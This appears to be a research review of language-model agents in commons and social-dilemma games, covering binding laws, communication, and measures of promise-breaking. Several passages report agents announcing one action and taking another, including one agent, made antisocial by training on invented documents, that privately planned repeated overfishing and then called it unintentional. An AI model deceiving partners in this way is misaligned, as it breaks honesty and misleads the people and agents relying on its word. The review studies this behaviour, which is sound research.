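In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents that could talk and pass binding laws. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program, tested it and voted on it. The simulation then carried out every law that won a majority, so agents could not simply ignore a catch limit. Failures in this game therefore mostly reflect which laws the agents passed rather than whether they kept their word.

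Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if its savings could not cover a shortfall. Rehm counted a run as successful if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had removed members by law. When the lake could sustainably supply 50 units per round, more than the 35 the agents needed, groups that could only talk succeeded in 52.5 percent of runs, and groups that could also pass laws succeeded in 75 percent. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for having run six tests.

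Laws helped much less when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, where the sustainable supply fell to 28 units, no group succeeded through talk alone and only one of 40 succeeded with laws.

Since 28 units are enough for exactly four agents, removing one member early would have solved the problem. Agents often proposed removals, but in the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named whom to remove would have removed two or more members. Only one of those 91 passed. The agents seem partly to have miscalculated, at least where the stock was still healthy. They also failed to agree, because agents facing removal almost never voted for it and those who would have stayed rarely did either.

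The wording of a proposal also strongly affected whether agents approved it. When Rehm put versions of one law to a vote, agents approved it 8 percent of the time if a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 percent if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters on the deferred version mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not overlooked it. Agents seem to have found it easier to agree on a rule before they knew whom it would hurt.

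Rehm tried three changes in the harshest version, including letting one agent enact laws alone and giving the group 100 spare units at the start. When one agent could enact laws alone, the success rate was 15 percent, not significantly better than with majority voting. The reserve raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The lake fell at most 7 units short per round, so the reserve could have covered the whole shortage over 12 rounds. Most groups with the reserve still failed, and they overfished about as often as groups without one. Deciding whom to sacrifice was evidently not their only difficulty.

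Letting the agents reason longer also raised the success rate to 27.5 percent. They proposed more removals and passed more of them, and all 11 successful groups had removed at least one member.

### Overuse that talk might have prevented

Agents that cannot communicate cannot negotiate agreements, but their failures show which problems communication would have to solve. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. They could not communicate or see what the others had previously taken. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible.

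The group needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve. The agents preserved the reserve when it could replenish at least that much, but emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replenish at most 9.17. To close the gap, each agent would have had to cut its use by only about half a kilowatt-hour from a nightly demand of 10, ignoring storage losses and wear.

To check whether depletion was avoidable, the researchers used a computer search to find the policy for all four agents that would maximize the group's service over time. This policy preserved the reserve. They also modelled users who cared only about their own service. These users depleted the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 90 percent of service in the current one, but preserved it at 95 percent, so selfishness alone does not explain why the agents depleted it.

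The agents behaved like impatient users, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Letting the agents chat could help distinguish these explanations. If a group agreed on a safe total and then exceeded it, miscalculation would no longer be a good explanation.

*MASTOC-LLM*, a grazing model in CoMSES Net's online library of simulations, lets researchers switch communication on or off. Three agents share a pasture and decide in each round whether to add a cow, remove one or keep the herd as it is. Experiments with the model produced four patterns of collapse, labelled Cooperative Paralysis, Defection Cascade, Overshoot-Panic and Hybrid Architecture Failure. Judging by the first three names, groups may fail because nobody adjusts, because one agent's defection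 spreads, or because agents overgraze and then overreact. The timing of the collapse depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could communicate, and how developers had trained the underlying model to behave. The experiments are preliminary, so these patterns are best treated as hypotheses.

### Large groups and powerful members

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups, again without communication. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies in words and then turned them into programs. The researchers instructed the models to write either selfish strategies or ones that served the group. The programs played anonymously and received only the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round.

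In the common-pool resource game, an agent could take a restrained share or twice as much. In a group of four that starts with a full stock, one agent that takes double leaves the next round's stock about 16 percent smaller, compared with under 1 percent in a group of 64. The selfish agent gets the same double share in both cases, but in the large group its choice barely reduces the stock it can draw on later.

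The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. They measured the total reward on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best). Populations that played in groups of four eventually reached 91, while those that played in groups of 64 reached 15. By then, 81 percent of users in the larger groups had chosen selfish instructions, compared with 44 percent in the smaller ones.

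Some groups did poorly even without selfish agents. When every strategy was meant to serve the group, groups of 64 using Gemini strategies scored only about 50, whereas Claude and GPT strategies did well at every group size. The Gemini strategies were less willing to cooperate unless others already did. A message such as "take the smaller share from the start" might have helped these groups, but would do less to restrain selfish agents.

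In small groups, one agent with enough power can do similar damage. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the "king" decides after seeing what the three other agents have taken and may take everything left. The agents cannot hold a discussion. Across six models, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs when the agents had equal power, but in only 7 with a king. When the king could also announce the size of the stock, truthfully or not, the resource lasted in only 4 of 30 runs.

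By contrast, in public goods experiments by Koukoumelis and colleagues, one-way messages from a single person substantially increased cooperation. The writer had no more power over the money than anyone else, so readers had less reason to fear that their own restraint would benefit only the writer.

### Reasoning models and sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models that reason at length before answering often cooperated less than other models in a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds without communicating. In each round, they chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. An agent could reward another by paying one token to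 give it one, or punish it by paying one token to take three away.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
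| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

*Results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The last five rows are reasoning models. High-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each had only one run.*

Avoiding sanctions only partly explains the low contributions. The medium-effort version of o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but still gave only about half its tokens. The high-effort version gave slightly more, yet earned less than the 40 tokens per round that everyone would get if nobody contributed. Its contributions should have raised average earnings to about 47.5 tokens, so punishment must have reduced each agent's earnings by around 10 tokens per round. Silent groups in the human experiments also punished one another, and lost much of what they had gained from restraint as a result.

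Rehm's results show that more reasoning can also help, but its effects in the energy study were mixed. Greater reasoning effort substantially reduced depletion by Gemini agents but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. The type of game probably explains part of the disagreement. In a public goods game, an agent that correctly calculates its own immediate payoff will contribute nothing, but when a stock regrows, the same agent may see that it will need the resource later.

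A later paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), compared language-model agents with people in a public goods game and found that costly punishment did not increase the agents' cooperation at any model size. Higher contributors tended to receive more punishment. Where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against.

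*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at ICML 2026, warns of overuse, failures to repair cooperation, and "punishment cascades". The public goods results show little sign of such cascades so far. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with how much it imposed in the next. This makes endless retaliation less likely, but it also suggests that punishment does not effectively deter these agents.

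## Comparing stated plans with actual harvests

To find out whether communication affected harvests, researchers have to compare what each agent said it would take with what it took, and estimate what it would have taken if no one had communicated.

### Measures of breach

Suppose five agents share a full 100-tonne lake under GovSim's rules and agree to take 10 tonnes each, but they take 10, 10, 12, 10 and 18. The breach rate is the share of harvests above the quota, here two out of five, or 40 percent. The average excess is the total taken above the quota divided by the number of agents, here 2 plus 8 tonnes divided by five, or 2 tonnes per agent. The group takes 60 tonnes instead of 50, which is 20 percent more than planned, so the lake grows back to only 80 tonnes.

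The breach rate and the average excess measure different things. If all five agents had taken 12 tonnes, the breach rate would have been 100 percent, but the average excess and the damage to the lake would have been the same.

An agent may also announce its own planned harvest, and the gap is what it took minus what it announced. If the agent that took 18 tonnes had announced 10, its gap would be 8 tonnes. If it had announced 18, its gap would be zero, though it would still have broken the agreement. A negative gap means that an agent took less than it announced. This is not a breach in the sense used here, but some studies count it as one.

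Catch figures can also fail to show a breach when fish are scarce. In the fishery that Ye and Steinhardt adapted from GovSim, an agent may receive less than it requested if total requests exceed the stock. An agent that agreed to take 10 tonnes, requested 18 and received 9 would look compliant, so researchers should compare the agreement with the request rather than the catch. Unlike GovSim, this fishery starts with a round in which agents can only talk, so even the first catch can break an agreement.

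The lake can stay healthy even when agents break their word. If the five agents had taken 18, 12, 8, 6 and 6 tonnes, the total would have been 50 and the lake would have refilled, but the breach rate would still have been 40 percent.

Full compliance does not prove that an agreement was good either. If the agents agree to catch 12 tonnes each and all comply, they empty the lake in the third month with a breach rate of zero.

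In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5-mini agents competed for territory-like resources while drawing on a common biosphere. The agents could declare whom they would attack next. When the instructions permitted lying, false declarations became more frequent, yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 46 percent in groups without information about past truthfulness. The declarations concerned attacks, so they were not promises to limit harvesting.

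### Signalling and listening

Even if agents do exactly what they announced, the announcements may not have affected anyone. This is a particular problem with reinforcement learners, whose symbols have no agreed meaning. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

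One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) ln[ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is how often the message and the action occur together, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose a fisher takes a small catch half the time and a large one the other half, and sends each of two symbols equally often. SC is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the symbol always matches the catch, 0.37 if it matches 90 percent of the time, and zero if the two are unrelated.

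Lowe and colleagues measure listening by the causal influence of communication. Like the influence reward that Jaques and colleagues gave their agents, it captures how much a different message would change the receiver's action probabilities in the same situation. Correlating messages with the receiver's actions across many rounds can miss listening. For example, suppose a partner sends a symbol for the left or right bay, and a fisher goes to that bay when fish are plentiful but to the other one when they are scarce. Over many seasons, the fisher might go left half the time after either symbol, even though the symbol determined the choice each season.

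Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed randomly every round. The agents exchanged symbols and then acted. In some versions, the program replaced each symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it.

| Actions per agent | SC, normal channel | SC, messages scrambled | SC, separate networks for messages and actions | Games in which changing the message had almost no effect |
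|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

*Results from Lowe and colleagues.*

The agents' messages predicted their actions just as well when no other agent could receive the messages. This is probably because the same network layers produced both, so situations that led to a particular action also tended to lead to a particular symbol. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the relationship almost disappeared. The agents also had little to gain from using the messages, because the payoffs they could already see predicted the other agent's action about as well as the payoffs and message together.

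If agents send one symbol before small catches and another before large ones, a researcher could easily mistake a by-product of training for a promise. Switching off the channel after training is also an unreliable test, since a network may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues recommend causal measures, and the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) likewise treats high causal influence as the decisive evidence. But Lowe and colleagues' measure covers only the receiver's next action, so it could miss a message that sets a quota for many later rounds.

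Researchers also disagree about what listening means. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then rejects the message. Under that definition, an agent that considers a proposed quota and decides not to follow it has listened. A narrower definition, which requires the message to change what the agent does, is more useful for judging whether talk protects a resource.

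Similar tests work with language models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied four small models in repeated two-player games. They replayed earlier decisions with the same history but removed the partner's message, replaced it with unrelated text, or changed who had apparently written it. This can separate the effect of the proposal in a message from the effect of any extra text in the prompt.

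That distinction matters because, without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B agents changed their action every round in 91.5 percent of cases. Across all models and games, messages reduced the rate of switching from 63.8 to 18.9 percent and made mutual cooperation more common. Some of this effect may have come from extra text interrupting a mechanical pattern. Steadier choices also don't show that agents kept their promises, since an agent can consistently break its word.

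### Private plan, public message and action

Researchers can ask a language-model agent to write a private plan before it speaks, then compare that plan with what the agent announces and what it does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Lie* with groups of five agents over ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote their plans, took turns announcing an action, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, the agents saw everyone's announcements and actions.

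In one of the six games, a fishing game, each agent could take up to 5 fish, but if the group took more than 15, nobody got anything. Every round started afresh, so a collapse did not affect later rounds.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch differed from announcement | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| – announcement already differed from private plan | 40.2% | 48.0% | 2.8% |
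| – announcement matched private plan | 34.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Catch differed, first round | 86% | 95% | 31% |
| Catch differed, last round | 71% | 41% | 7% |
| Average fish earned per agent and round (3 possible with equal shares) | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 |

*Fishing-game results for groups of identical agents, from Shi and colleagues.*

The Claude groups earned nothing in the first round, when 95 percent of their catches differed from what they had announced. They became more truthful and earned more over time. Llama agents mostly did what they had announced but earned only about two thirds of what was possible.

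These percentages do not measure a general tendency to lie. In a public goods game, the order of the models was almost reversed. Llama agents departed from their announcements 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and 19.8 percent for Claude. The measure also counts every mismatch, including those where an agent shows more restraint than it announced. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents repeatedly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

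In mixed groups, agents that didn't follow their announced plans could profit from agents that did. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents in the fishing game and announced first, its catch differed from its announcement 77 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the Llama agents. The Claude agent earned 3.58 fish per round, 1.5 more than the average Llama agent.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single-round versions of the same games. The prompt stated what the model and the others had supposedly announced, so the models did not choose their own promises. Each model then chose an action, which departed from its stated announcement in 56.6 percent of cases on average.

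| Model | Catch differed from announcement, fishing game with five agents | Mismatches in all games where the reasoning did not acknowledge the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 74% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38% | 70% |

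*Results from the single-round experiment. The last column combines the two lowest scores on a five-point awareness scale, across all group sizes.*

The highest rates can arise without any intent to deceive. The announcements covered all six possible catches equally, so a model that ignored its own announcement would catch a different amount five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini's result matches that rate.

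Some mismatches were also sensible. In one case, the lake collapsed if the total catch exceeded 9, and the three fishers announced catches of 2, 4 and 4. If everyone kept their word, nobody would get any fish. A model that took 1 instead of 2 saved the lake. The study still counted this as a lie, but it sorted lies by who gained from them and put this one in a category that benefits both the agent and the group.

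### Errors in coding free text

When agents talk freely, someone has to decide which sentences are promises, excuses or threats. Piatti and colleagues used eight categories to label messages in GovSim, and the labels agreed with a human reader's 72 percent of the time. That figure comes from only 100 messages, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 63 to 81 percent.

Some agreement also happens by chance. If the model and the human each put 60 percent of messages in one category and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, they would agree 38 percent of the time by labelling at random in those proportions. With an observed agreement rate of 72 percent, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.55. Piatti and colleagues don't report how often the model and the human used each category in the sample, so the actual kappa could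 be higher or lower.

The labels are least reliable for excuses and punishments, the messages that matter most after a breach. These made up only about 1 percent of the dialogue, so a random sample of 100 messages would contain about one. If 10 of 1,000 messages were really excuses or punishments, and the model wrongly gave that label to 3 percent of the others, it would produce about 30 false cases, three times the number of real ones. To check such labels, researchers need to sample extra messages from the rare categories.

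Automatic coding has similar problems in the single-round experiment, where GPT-5.1 rated whether a model's reasoning acknowledged that it was breaking its promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that when most of the models break a promise, they usually don't acknowledge it. The scores support this for only four of the nine models, unless neutral phrases such as "reconsidering" count as no acknowledgement. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons that a fisher should keep its promise to take no fish, but the recorded catch is 5. The recorded catch was the most common of five answers, so the quoted reasoning may have come from a different answer.

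Simple text measures don't need a judge but are harder to interpret. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents in a prediction market averaged 83.5 words in private messages and 40 in public ones. They may have been withholding information, but a public comment can also be short because it needs less explanation.

Researchers can avoid some coding of messages by asking every agent to announce a number alongside its free text. Gupta and colleagues instead let their language-model agents judge in words whether others had followed the group's rule, without a numerical threshold. This suits a rule such as "fish moderately", but two agents may disagree about whether anyone broke it.

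### Deception, mistakes and changed plans

An agent that takes 12 tonnes after agreeing to 10 may have lied, but it may also have forgotten the agreement, miscalculated its share, reacted to new information, or understood the promise differently. *Trilemma* (2026) defines deception by behaviour rather than intent. This makes deception easier to measure, but the cause matters for preventing the next breach. Researchers can test for each cause by changing one condition and leaving the rest of the game the same.

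| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | Hide individual catches from the group | Breaches become larger or more frequent |
| Forgetting | Repeat the agreement just before the harvest | Breaches largely disappear |
| Arithmetic error | Give each agent its share as a number | Breaches and accidental underharvesting both decrease |
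| Changed circumstances | Keep the stock and the others' behaviour as the agent expected | The agent keeps its promise |
| Vague promise | Ask the agent for a number before the harvest | The number matches what the agent takes |

Asking for a number may also strengthen a promise, so researchers should compare the result with how independent readers understood the original words.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation in the repeated fishing game, because the final prompt reminded each agent of its plan and announcement. A response to the other agents' announcements is more plausible. An agent might plan and announce a catch of 3, then learn that the other four have announced a total of 13. If it believes them, it can take only 2 without causing a collapse. This could explain some of GPT-5.2's unplanned mismatches.

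Overfishing after a correct calculation doesn't prove deception either. In GovSim, Llama-3-70B evidently failed to use sums that it could do.

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from an agent made antisocial by its training. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described most users of AI chatbots as exploitative. They then placed one such agent with four ordinary agents in each of 15 GovSim fishery groups. None of these groups sustained the fishery for 12 months, whereas groups of five ordinary agents always did. The antisocial agent exceeded its promised catch in 82 percent of the months that followed a promise.

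In one run, the agent took 30 tonnes in the first month and then accepted a limit of 10. It privately planned to take 12 in the second month, reasoning that the others would probably see such a small excess as a mistake. When they objected, it apologized and promised to comply. It planned the same excess for the third month and afterwards called its overfishing unintentional. Someone who saw only the catches and apologies could easily have mistaken these breaches for errors.

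Kumar and colleagues also trained agents on text about misaligned AI. One such agent was enough to ruin the lake in 10 of 15 groups. These agents hardly ever planned to mislead anyone and often described their catches as cooperative, so agents that cause similar damage can have very different private records.

Shi and colleagues warn that private plans are generated text and may not reflect the computation behind a model's decisions. Their prompt asked agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. *Trilemma* describes another difficulty, motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a conclusion it already favours. An agent might write a sincere-looking plan explaining why 12 tonnes is within the agreement. Giving it the correct figure and seeing whether it still takes 12 would be more informative than rereading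 the plan.

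## Whether artificial agents lack what makes human talk work

Talk between people seems to work mainly because many of them feel bound by their promises and can judge, to some extent, who else will keep theirs. Understanding the dilemma, feeling part of a group and expecting reproach probably also help.

Reinforcement learners have little of what makes human talk work unless a designer supplies it, for example through a shared reward or, as in Diplomacy, a rule for punishing breaches. In the fruit negotiations, a selfish agent could recognize its cooperative partner but exploited that partner.

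People can make up for some of what a learning algorithm lacks. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes S#, an algorithm that cooperates with people in repeated games when it can talk to them but often fails to when it can't. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) cite a 2018 experiment by Jacob Crandall and colleagues in which pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation. People already knew what the phrases meant, so the machine did not have to invent a language.

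Language-model agents start with human language, so any of the explanations for why talk works among humans could apply to them. Researchers can test some of these explanations by changing a message while keeping the game the same.

### Strategic content or any text at all

In September 2026, Lorè and colleagues reported such a test with four small models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a version of Chicken, and a game called Harmony, in which the cooperative action is best whatever the partner does.

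Harmony tests whether a model understands the payoffs, because players' interests don't conflict and a model that understands the game has no reason to change its action. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions between rounds 99.8 percent of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 92.7 percent. One-sentence messages cut these rates to 9.3 and 15.5 percent. Because neither model had responded sensibly to the payoffs even in this simpler game, messages in the dilemma may also have made their actions more consistent without helping them resolve a conflict of interest.

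To see which features of a message mattered, the researchers replayed games with the latest message replaced and calculated how likely each model was to switch actions between rounds.

| Text the model saw | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
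| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

*Reduction in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points, from Lorè and colleagues. Negative numbers mean more switching.*

Strategic content mattered for Qwen, whose choices were 21 points steadier with the partner's real message than with unrelated text under the same label. Unrelated text without a label steadied Falcon's choices as much as the real message did. Unrelated text attributed to the partner made all four models' choices less steady, so the models evidently responded to whatever the partner appeared to say.

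Granite's results show the limits of this method. The latest message hardly affected Granite, yet messages throughout a game reduced its switching by 73.5 points. The effect probably builds up through earlier messages and choices, which the replay left unchanged.

The table also offers weak evidence that Qwen did not treat its own word as binding. If it had, its own message should have steadied its choices at least as much as its partner's message did. The effect was only about a third as large, and smaller than that of unrelated text. The evidence is weak because an agent that consistently breaks its word can also make steady choices.

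*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks in games, contains templates for a related comparison. The partner can announce an action in formal language, present it as the ethical choice, have a strong record of honouring commitments, or sign a contract with damages for a breach. A model that judges credibility should respond most to the contract, then to the record, then to the moral wording, whereas a model that follows the tone of the text might respond to all of them alike.

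### One word in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four agents send one word each before a stag hunt. When the agents ran on four different models, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent. GPT-4o and o1-preview also never cooperated without a message and fully coordinated after one.

This success does not carry over to a shared-resource dilemma, because a fisher who believes the others will hold back gains more by overfishing, while a hunter who believes the others will hunt stag does best to join them. Agents with no reluctance to break a promise could therefore coordinate perfectly in the stag hunt and still overfish a shared lake until no fish are left.

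The same researchers also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game where four agents could punish one another at a cost. They used two multipliers for the common pool.

| Multiplier | Return to the giver per token | Contributions, without / with talk | Average earnings, without / with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 tokens | 48% / 71% | 184.4 / 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 1 token | 55% / 100% | 457.9 / 480.0 |

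*Results from Madmoun and Lahlou.*

With the higher multiplier, a giver gets the whole token back, so little of the dilemma remains, and talk brought contributions to 100 percent. With the lower multiplier, the agents faced a real dilemma, and talk increased giving but reduced earnings by 31 percent.

Since each token given adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, the extra giving should have raised average earnings. Punishment must have reduced earnings by more than the extra giving raised them. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Human groups that talked usually had less need to punish, so the agents' messages seem to have raised expectations that the agents weren't reliable enough to meet.

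### Judging who will keep their word

Type recognition requires an agent to weigh what a partner says against what the partner has done. Lorè and colleagues found that their models' responses to messages depended on the partner's recent behaviour. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested message made Gemma about 12 points more likely to switch if the partner had just cooperated, and 24 points less likely if the partner had not.

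But language models can give words too much weight. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 students in China who played six rounds with each of five GPT-4o agents and could talk before every decision. Eight other models then predicted the students' decisions. Given one cooperative and one uncooperative decision, the models could tell which was which 80 percent of the time from earlier decisions alone, and 70 percent of the time from conversation alone. Their predictions were no better with both than with earlier decisions alone.

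The models' predictions were least accurate when students' actions didn't match their words. When students announced an action they had not yet taken in that game, the models predicted a 69 percent chance that they would follow through, but students did so only 40 percent of the time. For students who had already broken their word in that game, the models predicted 49 percent cooperation, but the actual rate was 29 percent.

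The predictions improved when the researchers listed what each student had said and then done in every earlier round. Both predictions fell to 40 percent, which made the first correct but left the second too high. The models therefore had some ability to judge reliability, but they needed the evidence set out for them. They also made these forecasts with their reasoning switched off, so they might judge their own partners better in a game with it switched on.

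Models can also misjudge a partner in the opposite direction. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in every later round. This need not be an error, because defecting against a partner that always cooperates can be profitable when the number of rounds is known. But an agent that behaves this way can't repair an agreement after a single mistake, whereas the Indiana participants often did.

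### Group identity and reproach

There is little evidence that language-model agents have an equivalent of group identity. In the stag hunt, groups of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without talking, while groups of four different models never did. Group identity could explain this difference, but related models may also make the same choice simply because they are similar. An experimenter could test these explanations by telling unrelated models that they belong to the same family, and related models that they don't.

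Lorè and colleagues found that messages made choices less steady in five of their 96 comparisons, and all five involved social or team settings. This hints against a role for group identity, which should make talk especially useful when the prompt describes the game as a team activity. But the models were small, and steadiness is not the same as cooperation, so the result does not rule out such a role in larger models.

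Evidence on reproach is mixed. Some greedy newcomers in GovSim harvested less after the others had explained the norm, but an agent trained on antisocial documents apologized for overfishing and then planned to do it again. Explaining the norm also tells a newcomer how much to take, so the newcomers may have responded to that information rather than to disapproval. Researchers could isolate the effect of reproach by giving an agent the same information about the quota in a neutral message and in a critical one. If only the critical message reduced its next harvest, the agent would be sensitive to something like reproach.

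### Promises between people and machines

Experiments with human partners can also test an agent's word. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing.

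Students cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent with one chat before each game, and 85 percent with a chat before every round. When they could chat with a human partner before every round, they cooperated in about 77 percent of rounds. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about nine out of ten games, even without chat, so the improvement came mainly from the students. Without chat, the student was almost always the first to defect. One chat was apparently enough to persuade most students that GPT-5.2 would cooperate.

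The comparison with human partners is less secure, because the human pairs played at a different university from the students who chatted with GPT-5.2 and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The silent version was also run at the human pairs' university, but a difference between the two student populations is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept 94 to 98 percent of promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. These figures combine the students and GPT-5.2, but they mostly reflect how reliable GPT-5.2 was, because it talked about rules far more than the students did. The published percentages imply that it made about 418 of the 441 promises to cooperate conditionally in the version with one chat, and at least 94 of the 108 threats in the version with repeated chat.

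Even a selfish player could have kept these promises. With this game's payoffs, the threat of permanent defection makes cooperation worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 35 percent, and the actual chance was 80 percent. A game with a partner the player will never meet again is a better test of commitment.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran such a test with 1,152 students in China. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged four messages before each choice. Some played with people and others with GPT-4 agents, which had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. Agents with the fair persona balanced their own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to their own.

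Among students who knew what kind of partner they had, those who met fair agents cooperated about as much as those who met other people, while those who met the other two kinds of agent cooperated less. But students broke their agreements more often with all three kinds of agent than with people. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this experiment, put the rate of broken agreements with machines at more than half.

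Distrust does not fully explain these breaches. Students rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, and the cooperative agents consistently kept their promises. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which people expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person but felt less guilty about exploiting it. If guilt makes people keep their word, they may be less likely to keep a promise to a machine, even when they trust it to keep its promise to them.

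Other studies suggest that this reluctance depends on the setting. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports that about 60 to 80 percent of people committed to cooperation and followed through when their partner did the same across trials, whether that partner was human or artificial. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), an experiment with 3,552 people, trust and cooperation fell when ChatGPT made the partner's decision, but not when people were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine. Repeated contact lets people learn that a particular machine is reliable and gives them a selfish reason to keep it cooperating.

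An agent's personality can also affect whether people do what they say they will. In the game that Zhang and colleagues analysed, students defected after 27.6 percent of their announcements that they would cooperate. They kept 82 percent of their announcements to the agreeable agent, but 68 percent to the extraverted one. Personality also affected the agents' own choices, so the students may have been responding to how the agents played as much as to how they talked.

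### Inherited norms or a cooperative script

One explanation for why language models keep promises is that they have inherited a norm of doing so. They learn from text in which people usually keep their word and face criticism when they don't, and developers then train them to be honest and helpful. If so, a model should keep promises to strangers even when breaking them would benefit it, and it should keep a curt promise about as reliably as a friendly one.

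The other view is that models cooperate because a cooperative choice is the most natural continuation of a conversation in which everyone agreed to cooperate. If so, a new persona, lesson or incentive can displace cooperation even though the promise is still in the prompt. A friendly conversation without a promise should also work nearly as well as one with a promise.

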